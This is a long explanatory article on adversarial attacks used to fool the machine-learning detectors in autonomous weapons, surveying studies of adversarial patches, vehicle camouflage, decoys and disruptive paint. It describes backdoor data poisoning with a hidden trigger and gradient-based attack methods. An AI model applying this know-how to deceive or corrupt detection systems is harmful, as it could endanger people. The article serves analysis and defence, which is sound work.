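# Adversarial attacks as countermeasures to autonomous weapons

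## Autonomous weapons, countermeasures and adversarial examples

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Newer ones find their targets with machine learning software, which has learned from many labelled images what a tank or a soldier looks like. This software makes mistakes, and people who face these weapons can cause them deliberately. They can cover an object with a misleading pattern, put out dummies, send false radio signals or, where the system contains a language model, plant text that the model processes as an instruction. A countermeasure is any such action meant to make an enemy system fail or perform worse.

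In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the laws of war, Kwik (2024) calls the party that fields the AI system the "deployer" and the party that uses the countermeasure the "adversary". These terms are deliberately neutral because the attacker and defender can switch roles, at least in law, when one side makes the other side's weapon fire at the wrong target.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

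Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the United States has used since 2012, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this definition depends on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication. A radar-directed gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself can be autonomous, while a drone with far better software is semi-autonomous if it waits for a person's approval. The directive also has a category for operator-supervised weapons, which act by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with the academic phrase "human in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons with "human on the loop". The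 wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

A group of government experts, meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted the newer United Nations definition by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and criticises the text, which covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, the group's chair told delegates that the definition applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He added that a weapon still falls under the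 definition if people set a class of targets and the machine picks objects within it. A drone sent to hunt for any tank in an area therefore meets the definition.

The wording also covers more than the weapon itself. In a network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire. EJIL: Talk! argues that all three could count as parts of one autonomous weapon. Anyone trying to deceive such a system may therefore have to fool a camera far from the gun.

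The experts' draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have let states keep a minimum number of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, solely for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft is not yet a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states party to the convention met in November and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

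It is harder to establish how autonomous the weapons now in use are. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, states flatly that countries already develop and use weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention. Much of what armies use in 2026 is slightly less autonomous than that. Belligerents have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. Typically, a drone's recognition software marks likely targets in its video, a person approves one, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch of flight. This terminal guidance lets the drone hit its target even if jamming has cut its radio link. Changing a software setting can be enough to make such a drone fully autonomous, and an outsider who has only the wreck or a video clip usually cannot tell whether a person or the software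 chose the target. The difference matters less for countermeasures than it does in law, because supervised weapons use the same kinds of camera and model as fully autonomous ones and err on the same kinds of input.

### From camera to decision

A computer represents an image from a drone's camera as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A detector, a model that finds and labels objects in an image, uses this grid to draw a box around each object and assign it a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes across successive frames, so that it treats a truck as the same object after it passes behind a tree. Next, the system compares the result with data from other sensors, a step called data fusion. Finally, a rule or a person determines whether to engage.

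*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, centres on a surveillance system of this sort. The system takes data from optical cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. AI analyses each source separately, a fusion step combines the results, and human analysts check what the system reports.

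A false negative occurs when the system misses a real target. The detector may score the target below the threshold, the tracker may drop it, or the fusion step may discard the reading from the one sensor that picked it up. On a battlefield, this usually means that a vehicle or a soldier survives. A false positive is a report of a target that is not there, and its effects vary more. The weapon may fire on the deployer's own tanks. It may hit civilians, which some adversaries would welcome. Kwik observes that the adversary may not care what the weapon hits, so long as it spends its ammunition on something other than its intended target. In the RAND scenario, a flood of false reports ties up the analysts until the deployer has to ignore the system.

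A single error can be both a missed detection and a false one. When a detector labels a soldier a civilian, it misses a target and counts a civilian who isn't there. If a weapon does not fire when its detector counts too many civilians near a target, these false civilians protect the target. Real civilians can die if the detector misses them and the count is too low to stop the weapon from firing.

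The later stages can correct some of the detector's errors. Zhang and colleagues consider a pattern that fools the detector in 99 frames out of 100. In full-motion video, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a clever tracker. But their calculation treats frames as independent. Consecutive frames look much alike, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the detections would come in clumps with long gaps between them.

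If a system that fuses camera and radar data requires both sensors to agree, a dummy that fools only the camera fails, but an adversary can hide by defeating either one. If a detection by either sensor is enough, hiding requires defeating both, but a decoy has to fool only one. Human review, like requiring agreement, helps against decoys but not against hiding, because analysts who review positive detections can reject a decoy, but nobody looks at the images in which the detector found nothing.

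### The adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a trained model err. The textbook version starts from an input that the model handles correctly and looks for a small change that spoils the answer:

δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph of a school bus stored as pixel values, and y is its correct label. The trained model is f. The change is δ, one number for each pixel value, so x + δ is the altered photograph. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the loss is small across the training images, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image until the loss is large. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest alteration to any single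 pixel value, and ε is the limit on that size, usually low enough that a person doesn't notice the change. "Arg max" means "the choice that makes what follows as large as possible", and δ* is that choice.

Finding a good δ takes little guesswork. The calculus used in training also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and how steeply. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) summarises the fast gradient sign method of 2014 as computing this gradient and shifting the input in the direction that increases the loss.

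Tiny changes are enough to fool a model partly because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Random noise raises the loss at some of these numbers and lowers it at others, so nearly all of the effect cancels out. A change that follows the gradient raises the loss at every one. If the model responds roughly in proportion to the size of the change and the pixels matter about equally, following the gradient has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise of the same strength (about the square root of 150,000).

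*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, attributes models' dependence on such fragile patterns to their training data. A training set may contain stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but it cannot contain every alteration that somebody might make to one, and the model has no other source of information. A model with an excellent average record may fail completely on inputs unlike its training data, which are called "out of distribution". Military models are worse placed than most because, as Kwik remarks, labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarcer than those of dogs.

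Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that changes too small to see could make a classifier mislabel a photograph. After one such change, a classifier that had correctly labelled a school bus labelled it an ostrich. The changes were made to digital files, and an enemy can rarely edit the image inside a weapon's computer, so the effect mattered little for war unless it also worked with physical objects.

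In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to fool an image classifier. Anyone would recognise it as a turtle, but Google's classifier labelled photographs of it "rifle" with around 90% certainty, even when the team rotated and flipped the object. The researchers had access to the classifier's parameters and photographed a small object at close range. Their result is weak evidence of how such patterns would work on a vehicle that a drone films through haze from a kilometre away, and printed patterns on real vehicles have had much more mixed success.

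### What the adversary has to know

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and one made without access to it is called a black-box attack. An outsider can send thousands of images to a commercial web service and study the answers, but a defender can't do this with an enemy missile in flight. The remaining option is to train a stand-in model, compute the attack on it and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model.

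Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on what the adversary knows about the target network. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and it labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming the adversary knew something different. "Architecture" here means the network's layout without its parameters.

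| What the adversary knew | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The white-box attack lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, and keeping the model completely secret prevented ten points of that loss. The team then blurred the stand-in model's training images to imitate an adversary with different sensors, and accuracy recovered only to 20%.

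These figures come from digital edits to very small images and a simple model, and the team warns that rates will vary from case to case. It also expects that an adversary would struggle to build a good stand-in for a military system. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, doubt that gradient attacks are the most practical route, because someone who has already broken into the computers around a model has easier ways to corrupt its output. However, many weapons may run copies of one model, in which case a pattern that fools one can fool the rest without needing to transfer to a different model. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has compared this to a monoculture.

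All these attacks alter the model's inputs and leave the model itself unchanged. In data poisoning, the adversary tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes errors. A crude method is to swap labels. A subtler one is to plant a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. In an experiment that Smith and Ingram describe, a yellow square on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers have no reason to include the trigger. Poisoning requires some access, but perhaps not much, since developers gather data from the open internet and outsource the labelling. According to Kwik, even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for a drone project.

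### Three ways to defeat a sensor

Smoke denies information to a camera, and jamming does the same to a radio receiver by drowning the signal in noise. A dummy tank gives the sensor false information, and would also fool a person looking at the same image. An adversarial example exploits an error that a model makes but a person would not. Disruptive paint also exploits this kind of error. Its conspicuous pattern makes an object such as a truck look unlike anything in the model's training images, although the pattern has not been computed against a model.

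The Belfer Center report plays down the difference between decoys such as dummy tanks and adversarial objects such as the turtle. In 1944, the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German reconnaissance took them for an invasion force. The report argues that AI has the same weakness because it also relies on patterns. (Historians give much of the credit for that deception to double agents and false radio traffic.) However, the report acknowledges that the balloons had to look like tanks, while a few stray marks may be enough to fool a model. This difference determines which remedy works. A person who checks the image will see through the stray marks but may well mistake the balloon for a tank. More training can correct an error peculiar to the model, but it cannot recover visual information hidden by smoke.

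Radar countermeasures can be harder to classify. A corner reflector sends radar pulses strongly back to their source and appears as a bright spot in a radar image. When Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on vehicles in such images, their detector's score for finding and correctly naming objects fell from 57% to 32%. The reflectors could have hidden the vehicles with glare, which would be denial of information, or the model could have made errors even though the information was still there. After the team trained the detector on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56%, so the images had still contained the information. The team expects that reflections strong enough to cover the whole scene would hide everything, in which case the same device would count as denial.

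A transmitter that feeds a radar false echoes is a decoy, like a dummy tank, rather than an attack specifically on AI. Although it puts invented data into a digital system, it exploits the way imaging radar works, so it can deceive human analysts too. Zhang and colleagues add that an adversary with such a transmitter has no reason to settle for noise that fools only the model.

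## Adversarial patches and camouflage patterns

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, computed against a model, that makes a detector miss or mislabel an object. A patch alters only one region of an image but can alter it completely, whereas a textbook adversarial example makes tiny changes to every pixel. The adversary can therefore print the patch and let the enemy's camera record it. When the pattern covers an entire vehicle, researchers usually call it adversarial camouflage. Such patterns can remove nearly every detection in digital images, but their measured effect on real vehicles outdoors has ranged from large to undetectable.

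### How a local pattern can hide a whole object

A detector scores each box using many parts of the image. In a much simplified model, the wheels, windows, roof edges and shadow each add some evidence for a vehicle, and the detector converts the total into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−total). If the evidence adds up to +4, the confidence is 98%. Nothing in training limits how strongly an unfamiliar pattern can count against a vehicle. A pattern that contributes −5 brings the total to −1 and the confidence to 27%. Software that discards boxes below 50% then drops the vehicle, even though its wheels and windows are as visible as before. Real detectors combine evidence in more complicated ways, but the pattern still only has to outweigh the other evidence.

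*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested decals meant for vehicles seen from almost straight above and mapped which parts of an image supported a model's answer. The decals weakened the evidence for a vehicle underneath the decal. They did not draw the model's response to themselves, although patches are often described as distractions that do this.

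Ordinary camouflage, such as a net or green paint, reduces the visible difference between a vehicle and its surroundings, so it helps against both people and models. An adversarial patch works only on models, often only on some of them, and usually makes the vehicle more conspicuous to people.

An adversarial patch that a person would notice can still be useful if nobody looks at the image. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, notes that drones collect more video than people can inspect. The researchers expect operators to see only the images in which a detector has found something. They add that camouflage nets are hard to spread quickly over something as large as an aircraft, and that the aircraft's outline may show through anyway.

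In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, asks whether such patterns are camouflage at all. He pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches rather than the objects they were meant to hide. On 1,029 test images, the detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The test used the same ten patches as the training, so it shows that known patches are easy to find, but new ones might be harder.

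### Patches in digital images

The TNO team computed patches to hide parked aircraft from YOLOv2, an older model from a family of fast detectors used in most of this research. The team had full access to the model. It computed the patches from 2,200 aerial and satellite pictures containing aircraft and tested them on another 850.

The team measured the result in average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. It treated the detector's output on unaltered images as correct, so those images scored 100% by definition. The most effective patch lowered the score to 5.6%, but a patch of random noise of the same size lowered it to 52.3%, so about half of the loss came from covering part of the aircraft. The pattern mattered much more with a smaller patch. Noise lowered the score only to 94.0%, while the computed pattern lowered it to 37.8%.

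The team did not print any of these patches but expected printed ones to work about as well, because other researchers had hidden people from detectors with printed patterns.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an tested patches for aircraft against a wider range of detectors in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. Average precision fell by up to 87.86% in white-box attacks and up to 85.48% in black-box attacks. These are the largest drops, but the small difference between them suggests that, in digital images, a patch computed on one detector can work almost as well on another. The team also tried printed patches, but only at reduced scale.

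*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports similar digital results for cars with YOLOv3. Without patches, the detector's average precision was 56%. Computed patches lowered it to between 4% and 11%, and random patterns to between 20% and 40%, depending on the arrangement. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but by their own figures, random patterns alone produce between a third and nearly three-quarters of it. A study that reports only the total drop can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a patch's computed design.

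### RAND's drone test

In a 2022 study for RAND, Zhang and colleagues examined whether an adversary could use such attacks in war. Their experiment on attacker knowledge was encouraging for the adversary, because keeping the model secret prevented little of the damage. They suggest one possible reason is that the standard image dataset is very homogeneous, so a stand-in model trained on part of it may closely resemble the real one. An army that had to train a stand-in on its own photographs would probably get a worse match.

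In the physical drone test, a professional drone photographer filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. The Jeep was filmed with and without patches, from altitudes of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team then ran three detectors on the video. Two were trained on overhead images of towns and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The team computed its patches with complete knowledge of all three detectors, which is the best case for an adversary.

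When the team pasted the patches into digital images, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three models. On the real Jeep, the patches had an effect only up to an altitude of roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because above that the camera could not resolve the pattern. In the study's examples from that height, the detectors marked the Jeep as two separate objects, and a weapon could still have aimed at either.

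The study tested only one vehicle, a Jeep, at one site. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The study gives no detection rates for the printed patches, so readers cannot tell how gradually the effect faded.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks that hide objects are possible in theory but infeasible in most military cases. A patch that worked at realistic surveillance distances would be far too large for a moving vehicle, and an adversary often has cheaper methods that need no knowledge of the model. In their experiment with recorded speech, plain static also worked better than a computed attack. Static lowered a model's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 56%, while the computed attack lowered it to 70%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the computed attack was designed for a different kind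 of speech model. They also could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that the literature contains cherry-picked examples.

### Other tests on real vehicles

A test at the University of Adelaide had gone better for the adversary. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches for three cars. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above RAND's 100 feet. The patches lowered the detector's average confidence that a car was present by between 25% and 80%. (The text of the study puts the upper end at 85%, which is more than any value in its table.)

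The patch's effect varied widely from car to car. In the car park, it cut detection confidence by 79% for a blue car in the shade and by 25% for a white car in the sun. The study shows unpatched cars there with scores above 0.9. If the white car started at about 0.9, it still averaged nearly 0.7 with the patch, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have reported it.

Differences in the tests help reconcile the Adelaide and RAND results. A pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills in the image, and therefore on the lens and sensor as well as the altitude. RAND's 100-foot limit applies to its own patches and camera, and a sharper camera would have resolved the pattern from higher up. The Adelaide team also had an easier task because it computed its patches from pictures of the same street and car park where it later used them, and counted lower confidence as success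 even if the detector still found the car.

The successful field test in Woo and Lee's paper, in which a drone photographed printed patches from the air, is the Adelaide team's and not a second one. The table of physical results credits the Adelaide paper, and its scores and total numbers of video frames are identical to that paper's. Only the digital results are new. They confirm one of the Adelaide team's observations, that the arrangement of patches that works best in digital images is not the one that works best in print. Shrestha and colleagues cite the Adelaide paper as evidence that patches survive printing, and Woo and Lee's as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, but both citations rest on tests of the same three cars.

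Di, Cai and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology have since tested a whole vehicle, in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (2026). They covered the bodywork of a Peugeot 307 with a pattern from earlier work, computed against YOLOv3. They took 394 photographs outdoors, some before and some after the wrapping, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up, and compared the results with those from simulated cars and scale models. The table gives the share of vehicles that each detector missed, first without the pattern and then with it.

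| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

Di and colleagues estimate that the pattern lost about 60% of its effect on YOLOv5, the oldest of the three detectors, between the simulation and the real car. The loss was 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR, which uses a newer type of network.

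One reason is that the detectors missed between 13% and 29% of the simulated cars even without a pattern (the first number in each pair), but missed the real car at most 5% of the time. A pattern can more easily hide a car that a detector already has trouble recognising. Scale models are not a reliable intermediate test either, since YOLOv5 missed fewer of them with the pattern than without it.

Even the small effects on the real car may be partly noise. Two older detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, had miss rates 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points lower after the wrapping. The pattern probably did not make the car easier to find, since the two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, in different light and from different camera positions. If such differences can shift the miss rate by three points, the 2.5-point increase for RT-DETR is weak evidence that the pattern worked. On the other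 hand, the team had to stretch and cut a pattern made for another model of car to fit the Peugeot, which may have weakened it.

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most cautious test, which is also among the most recent. They computed decals that allowed for the colours of one particular printer, the flat surface available on a vehicle and the loss of fine detail at altitude, and compared each decal with a control of the same size. Against the four detectors in their simulation, much of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof, and the decals outperformed the controls by at most 2.6 percentage points. They did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The team detected no effect when it photographed printed decals, but this physical test was too weak to rule out the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted, because its upper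 bound was 13.3%.

Work since 2022 supports RAND's doubts about printed patterns on vehicles, but not a fixed limit of 100 feet. Further tests could give different results, because each test so far used a few vehicles at most and none involved an actual weapon.

### The 3.3-second calculation

Even a patch that nearly always works may not be enough against video. At 30 frames per second, a patch with a 99% success rate fails on average once every 100 frames, or about every 3.3 seconds, which is the interval Zhang and colleagues give.

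If errors in successive frames are independent, as the study assumes, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for n frames is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 5% over ten seconds (300 frames) and about one in 70 million over a minute.

Real video does not behave like this, because successive frames are so alike. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used 30-frame-per-second footage of military vehicles driving in circles. They trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame, because neighbouring frames "only show minor differences".

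Suppose a patch works or fails for half a second at a time. With the same 1% failure rate, the detector finds the vehicle once every 50 seconds on average. The vehicle's chance of staying hidden for ten seconds rises from 5% to 82%, and its chance for a full minute is 30%. Half a second is only an illustration, since the view from a drone diving at its target changes faster, while a hovering drone may see a parked vehicle from the same angle for minutes.

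Correlated errors also have a disadvantage for the adversary. Many trackers start to follow an object only after several detections in quick succession, to filter out one-frame mistakes. If errors were independent, a tracker that needed two detections in a row would take almost six minutes on average to start a track, and one that needed three would take about nine hours. If failures last half a second, each one supplies fifteen detections in a row, more than enough to start a track. RAND's assumption of independent errors therefore makes glimpses of the vehicle seem more frequent but less useful than they would be.

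Once a tracker is following an object, it can bridge gaps in detection by estimating where the object has gone. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied this in software for self-driving cars and found that attacks on the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect tracking, which no technique then available could do. RAND's hypothetical patch, at 99%, would just exceed that threshold, so a clever tracker is less certain to cope than the study suggests. Jia and colleagues also devised an attack on the tracker itself, which succeeded nearly every time after altering three frames on average, although only in recorded driving video.

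No printed pattern on a real vehicle has come close to 99%. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of cases, and the newer detectors missed it less often. If that 17% rate held in video, YOLOv5 would still find the car in about 25 of every 30 frames.

### The gap between laboratory and field

Distance is the best-documented obstacle. As the camera moves away, the pattern shrinks to a few blurred pixels, while the vehicle's outline stays recognisable for longer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone while testing defences against them. Average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to just nine metres. RAND gives 250 kilometres as a plausible distance for a surveillance aircraft.

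Detectors remain vulnerable at long range if the adversary can alter the image directly, so the limit on physical patches comes from printing and optics. Van Lier and colleagues computed a nearly invisible change from footage of vehicles at 1,500 metres and added it digitally to footage from other distances, up to 4,500 metres. The detector's score typically fell by more than 95%. But this attack requires access to the camera or its data stream, which the team considers unlikely in a well-protected military system.

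An attack drone's camera first sees a vehicle from far away, when a pattern printed on it is too blurred to work. By the time the drone is close enough for the pattern to work, its tracker may already be following the vehicle. The pattern would then have to break that track as well as prevent a new detection.

The strongest reports of success come from closer range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detection system failed completely when volunteers wore printed patches in front of surveillance cameras, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and viewing angle. The result may not carry over to aerial weapons, because a person near a fixed camera presents a larger and steadier pattern than a vehicle under a drone. It is more relevant to armed robots or guns that detect people at ground level.

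An adversary can't choose the angle from which a drone views a patch. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested patches under controlled conditions in a room at Graz University of Technology. The patches still worked when tilted somewhat away from the camera, but lost their effect after a modest rotation in the plane of the image.

A pattern on a vehicle may work better when seen from above, because the wheels are hidden and the painted roof fills most of the view. When Di and colleagues photographed the wrapped Peugeot from a drone, detectors labelled it a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. They conclude that overhead views are especially vulnerable, but their evidence is thin. They present 26 pictures, with no miss rates and no comparison with the unwrapped car from the same position. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs, which rarely show cars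 from directly above, so they might have mislabelled an ordinary Peugeot too.

Lighting also affects how well a pattern works. In the Graz experiments, a printed patch stopped working when the picture was overexposed, whereas the digital version worked at every brightness. Coloured light was even harder to simulate. The team trained a small network to simulate a coloured lamp, but it greatly overstated the patch's effect. With the patch in view, the detector scored 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the simulated one. Dusk also weakens patterns, probably because cameras record less fine detail. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 7.6% of evening photographs, less than half the daytime rate.

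Researchers disagree about how much printing contributes to the gap between digital and physical performance. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) names the mismatch between digital and printed colours as one of two main causes, along with noise from the environment. Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could reproduce and restricted their patterns to those from the start. In simulation, this made the patterns weaker against some models and stronger against others. Limited colours therefore need not weaken a pattern that is designed around them. Lighting and distance are harder to allow for, because the adversary does not control them.

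The adversary usually doesn't know the model, either. The Xi'an benchmark found only a small difference between white-box and black-box results, but it used digital images, where even the weaker attack is more than strong enough. On the real Peugeot, the pattern had little effect, and it was weakest on the detectors least like the one it was computed against. A weapon's software may differ even more, and the deployer can replace it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deployer who notices a particular patch can easily retrain the model to recognise it. But a successful patch is hard to notice because it produces no report for anyone to check.

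A pattern made for a visible-light camera does not hide a vehicle from radar or from a receiver that picks up its radio. This is a serious problem against a large surveillance system but a much smaller one against a cheap drone that carries only a camera. Having several sensors also helps only if the software combines their data well. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Although nobody had tried to deceive the car, its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross its path. A weapon with the same flaw could lose track of a vehicle that it kept reclassifying as a car, a bottle or a snowboard, even if its sensors detected something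 there the whole time.

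## Decoys and disruptive paint

Adversarial patches are hard to make because they have to be computed against a model. Decoys and disruptive paint require no such computation, and Russia has used both in its war against Ukraine. Decoys are meant to cause false positives, and disruptive paint false negatives. Armies' use of these methods is well documented, but there is very little evidence of how often they have fooled AI.

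### Why neither needs the enemy's model

A tank detector has to respond to the appearance of a tank, so anything that looks enough like one will trigger it, whatever the detector's parameters are. The adversary has real tanks to copy. A better detector is not necessarily harder to deceive, because recognising a half-hidden tank in poor light requires accepting incomplete evidence, which a dummy can also provide.

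Disruptive paint requires the adversary to know its own vehicles, but not the detector's model. The deployer trains the detector on pictures of those vehicles as they have looked so far, so the adversary can paint them to look different. But it has to guess which pattern will work. A computed pattern lowers the detector's score as steeply as possible, while painted stripes may weaken some of the features that identify a truck and strengthen others, so they have to cover much of the vehicle. In the TNO tests on parked aircraft, random noise greatly lowered the detector's score only when the patches were large.

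Crude methods also seem more practical in computer security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues of no concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients to evade detection. It describes simple, blind changes as the most practical attacks. The analogy with war is loose, but an army has no easier access to the model inside an enemy drone than an intruder has to a company's security software.

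### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) tells the best-known story of people evading a detector by looking odd, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to warn infantry squads of people approaching. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to supply training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot before it detected them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines.

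The story rests on Root's recollection. He was in a position to know, since DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) names him as the manager of Squad X, the programme involved. That article describes trials with Marines in the Californian desert but doesn't mention the game. The published story also omits the baseline detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot. The tricks probably helped, because even a robot that missed half of all ordinary walkers would miss eight in a row only once in 256 attempts, if the eight were independent (the pairs who moved together were not). Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023, and detectors have improved since.

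Whether somersaults count as an adversarial attack depends on the definition. Much of the literature reserves the term "adversarial example" for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly, and hiding a walking man under a box is too large a change to qualify. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises this restriction because the rules researchers set themselves do not match real security problems. The paper adopts a definition by Goodfellow and colleagues that depends on the attacker's intention rather than the size of the change. By that definition, the Marines were attackers because they chose their inputs to make the model err, even though they improvised and computed nothing.

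A removal man who happens to carry a large box past the same robot would not be an attacker, even if he produced the same image. The model would fail in both cases for the same reason, so more varied training data would fix both. Intention changes how often the failure occurs. If one visitor in 10,000 walks about under a box, the weakness hardly affects the detector's average accuracy, and its developers may never notice it. But an adversary who discovers the weakness can make every soldier carry a box.

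The Marines also knew more about the model than a real enemy would. They had no access to its parameters, but they had spent six days providing its training data, so they knew that the data showed people walking and little else. An army that repaints its trucks can only assume that the enemy's training images show the trucks in their usual colours.

### Tyres on bombers

Satellite pictures from late August 2023 showed tyres laid across the wings of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other aircraft. Some observers outside Russia guessed that the tyres gave physical protection against drones.

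*Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, an early analysis in The War Zone, raised another possibility. Some cruise missiles find their target by comparing an infrared image with stored pictures, and the tyres could break up a bomber's heat pattern so that the two no longer match. The timing fits this explanation, since Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which have infrared imaging seekers, and was starting to use a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly has one too. Such seekers do not necessarily use machine learning, so the tyres may have begun as a countermeasure to an older technique and only later become an example of how to fool AI.

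In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a Washington event that September, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, describes a model looking for a plane from above. With tyres on the wings, she says, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She calls this the "classic unclassified example". She argues that soldiers should be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves, because six months of work on tyres is wasted if the enemy then puts something else on the wings.

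The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as confirmation of Russia's motive, but Moore did not mention Russia in that passage or explain why anyone had put tyres on a plane. Her remark is decent evidence that tyres confuse some models, since her job gave her a view of such tests, but she gave no error rates. Russia may plausibly have laid out the tyres for this purpose, but that is still an inference, and nobody has shown that they saved an aircraft.

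### Zebra trucks

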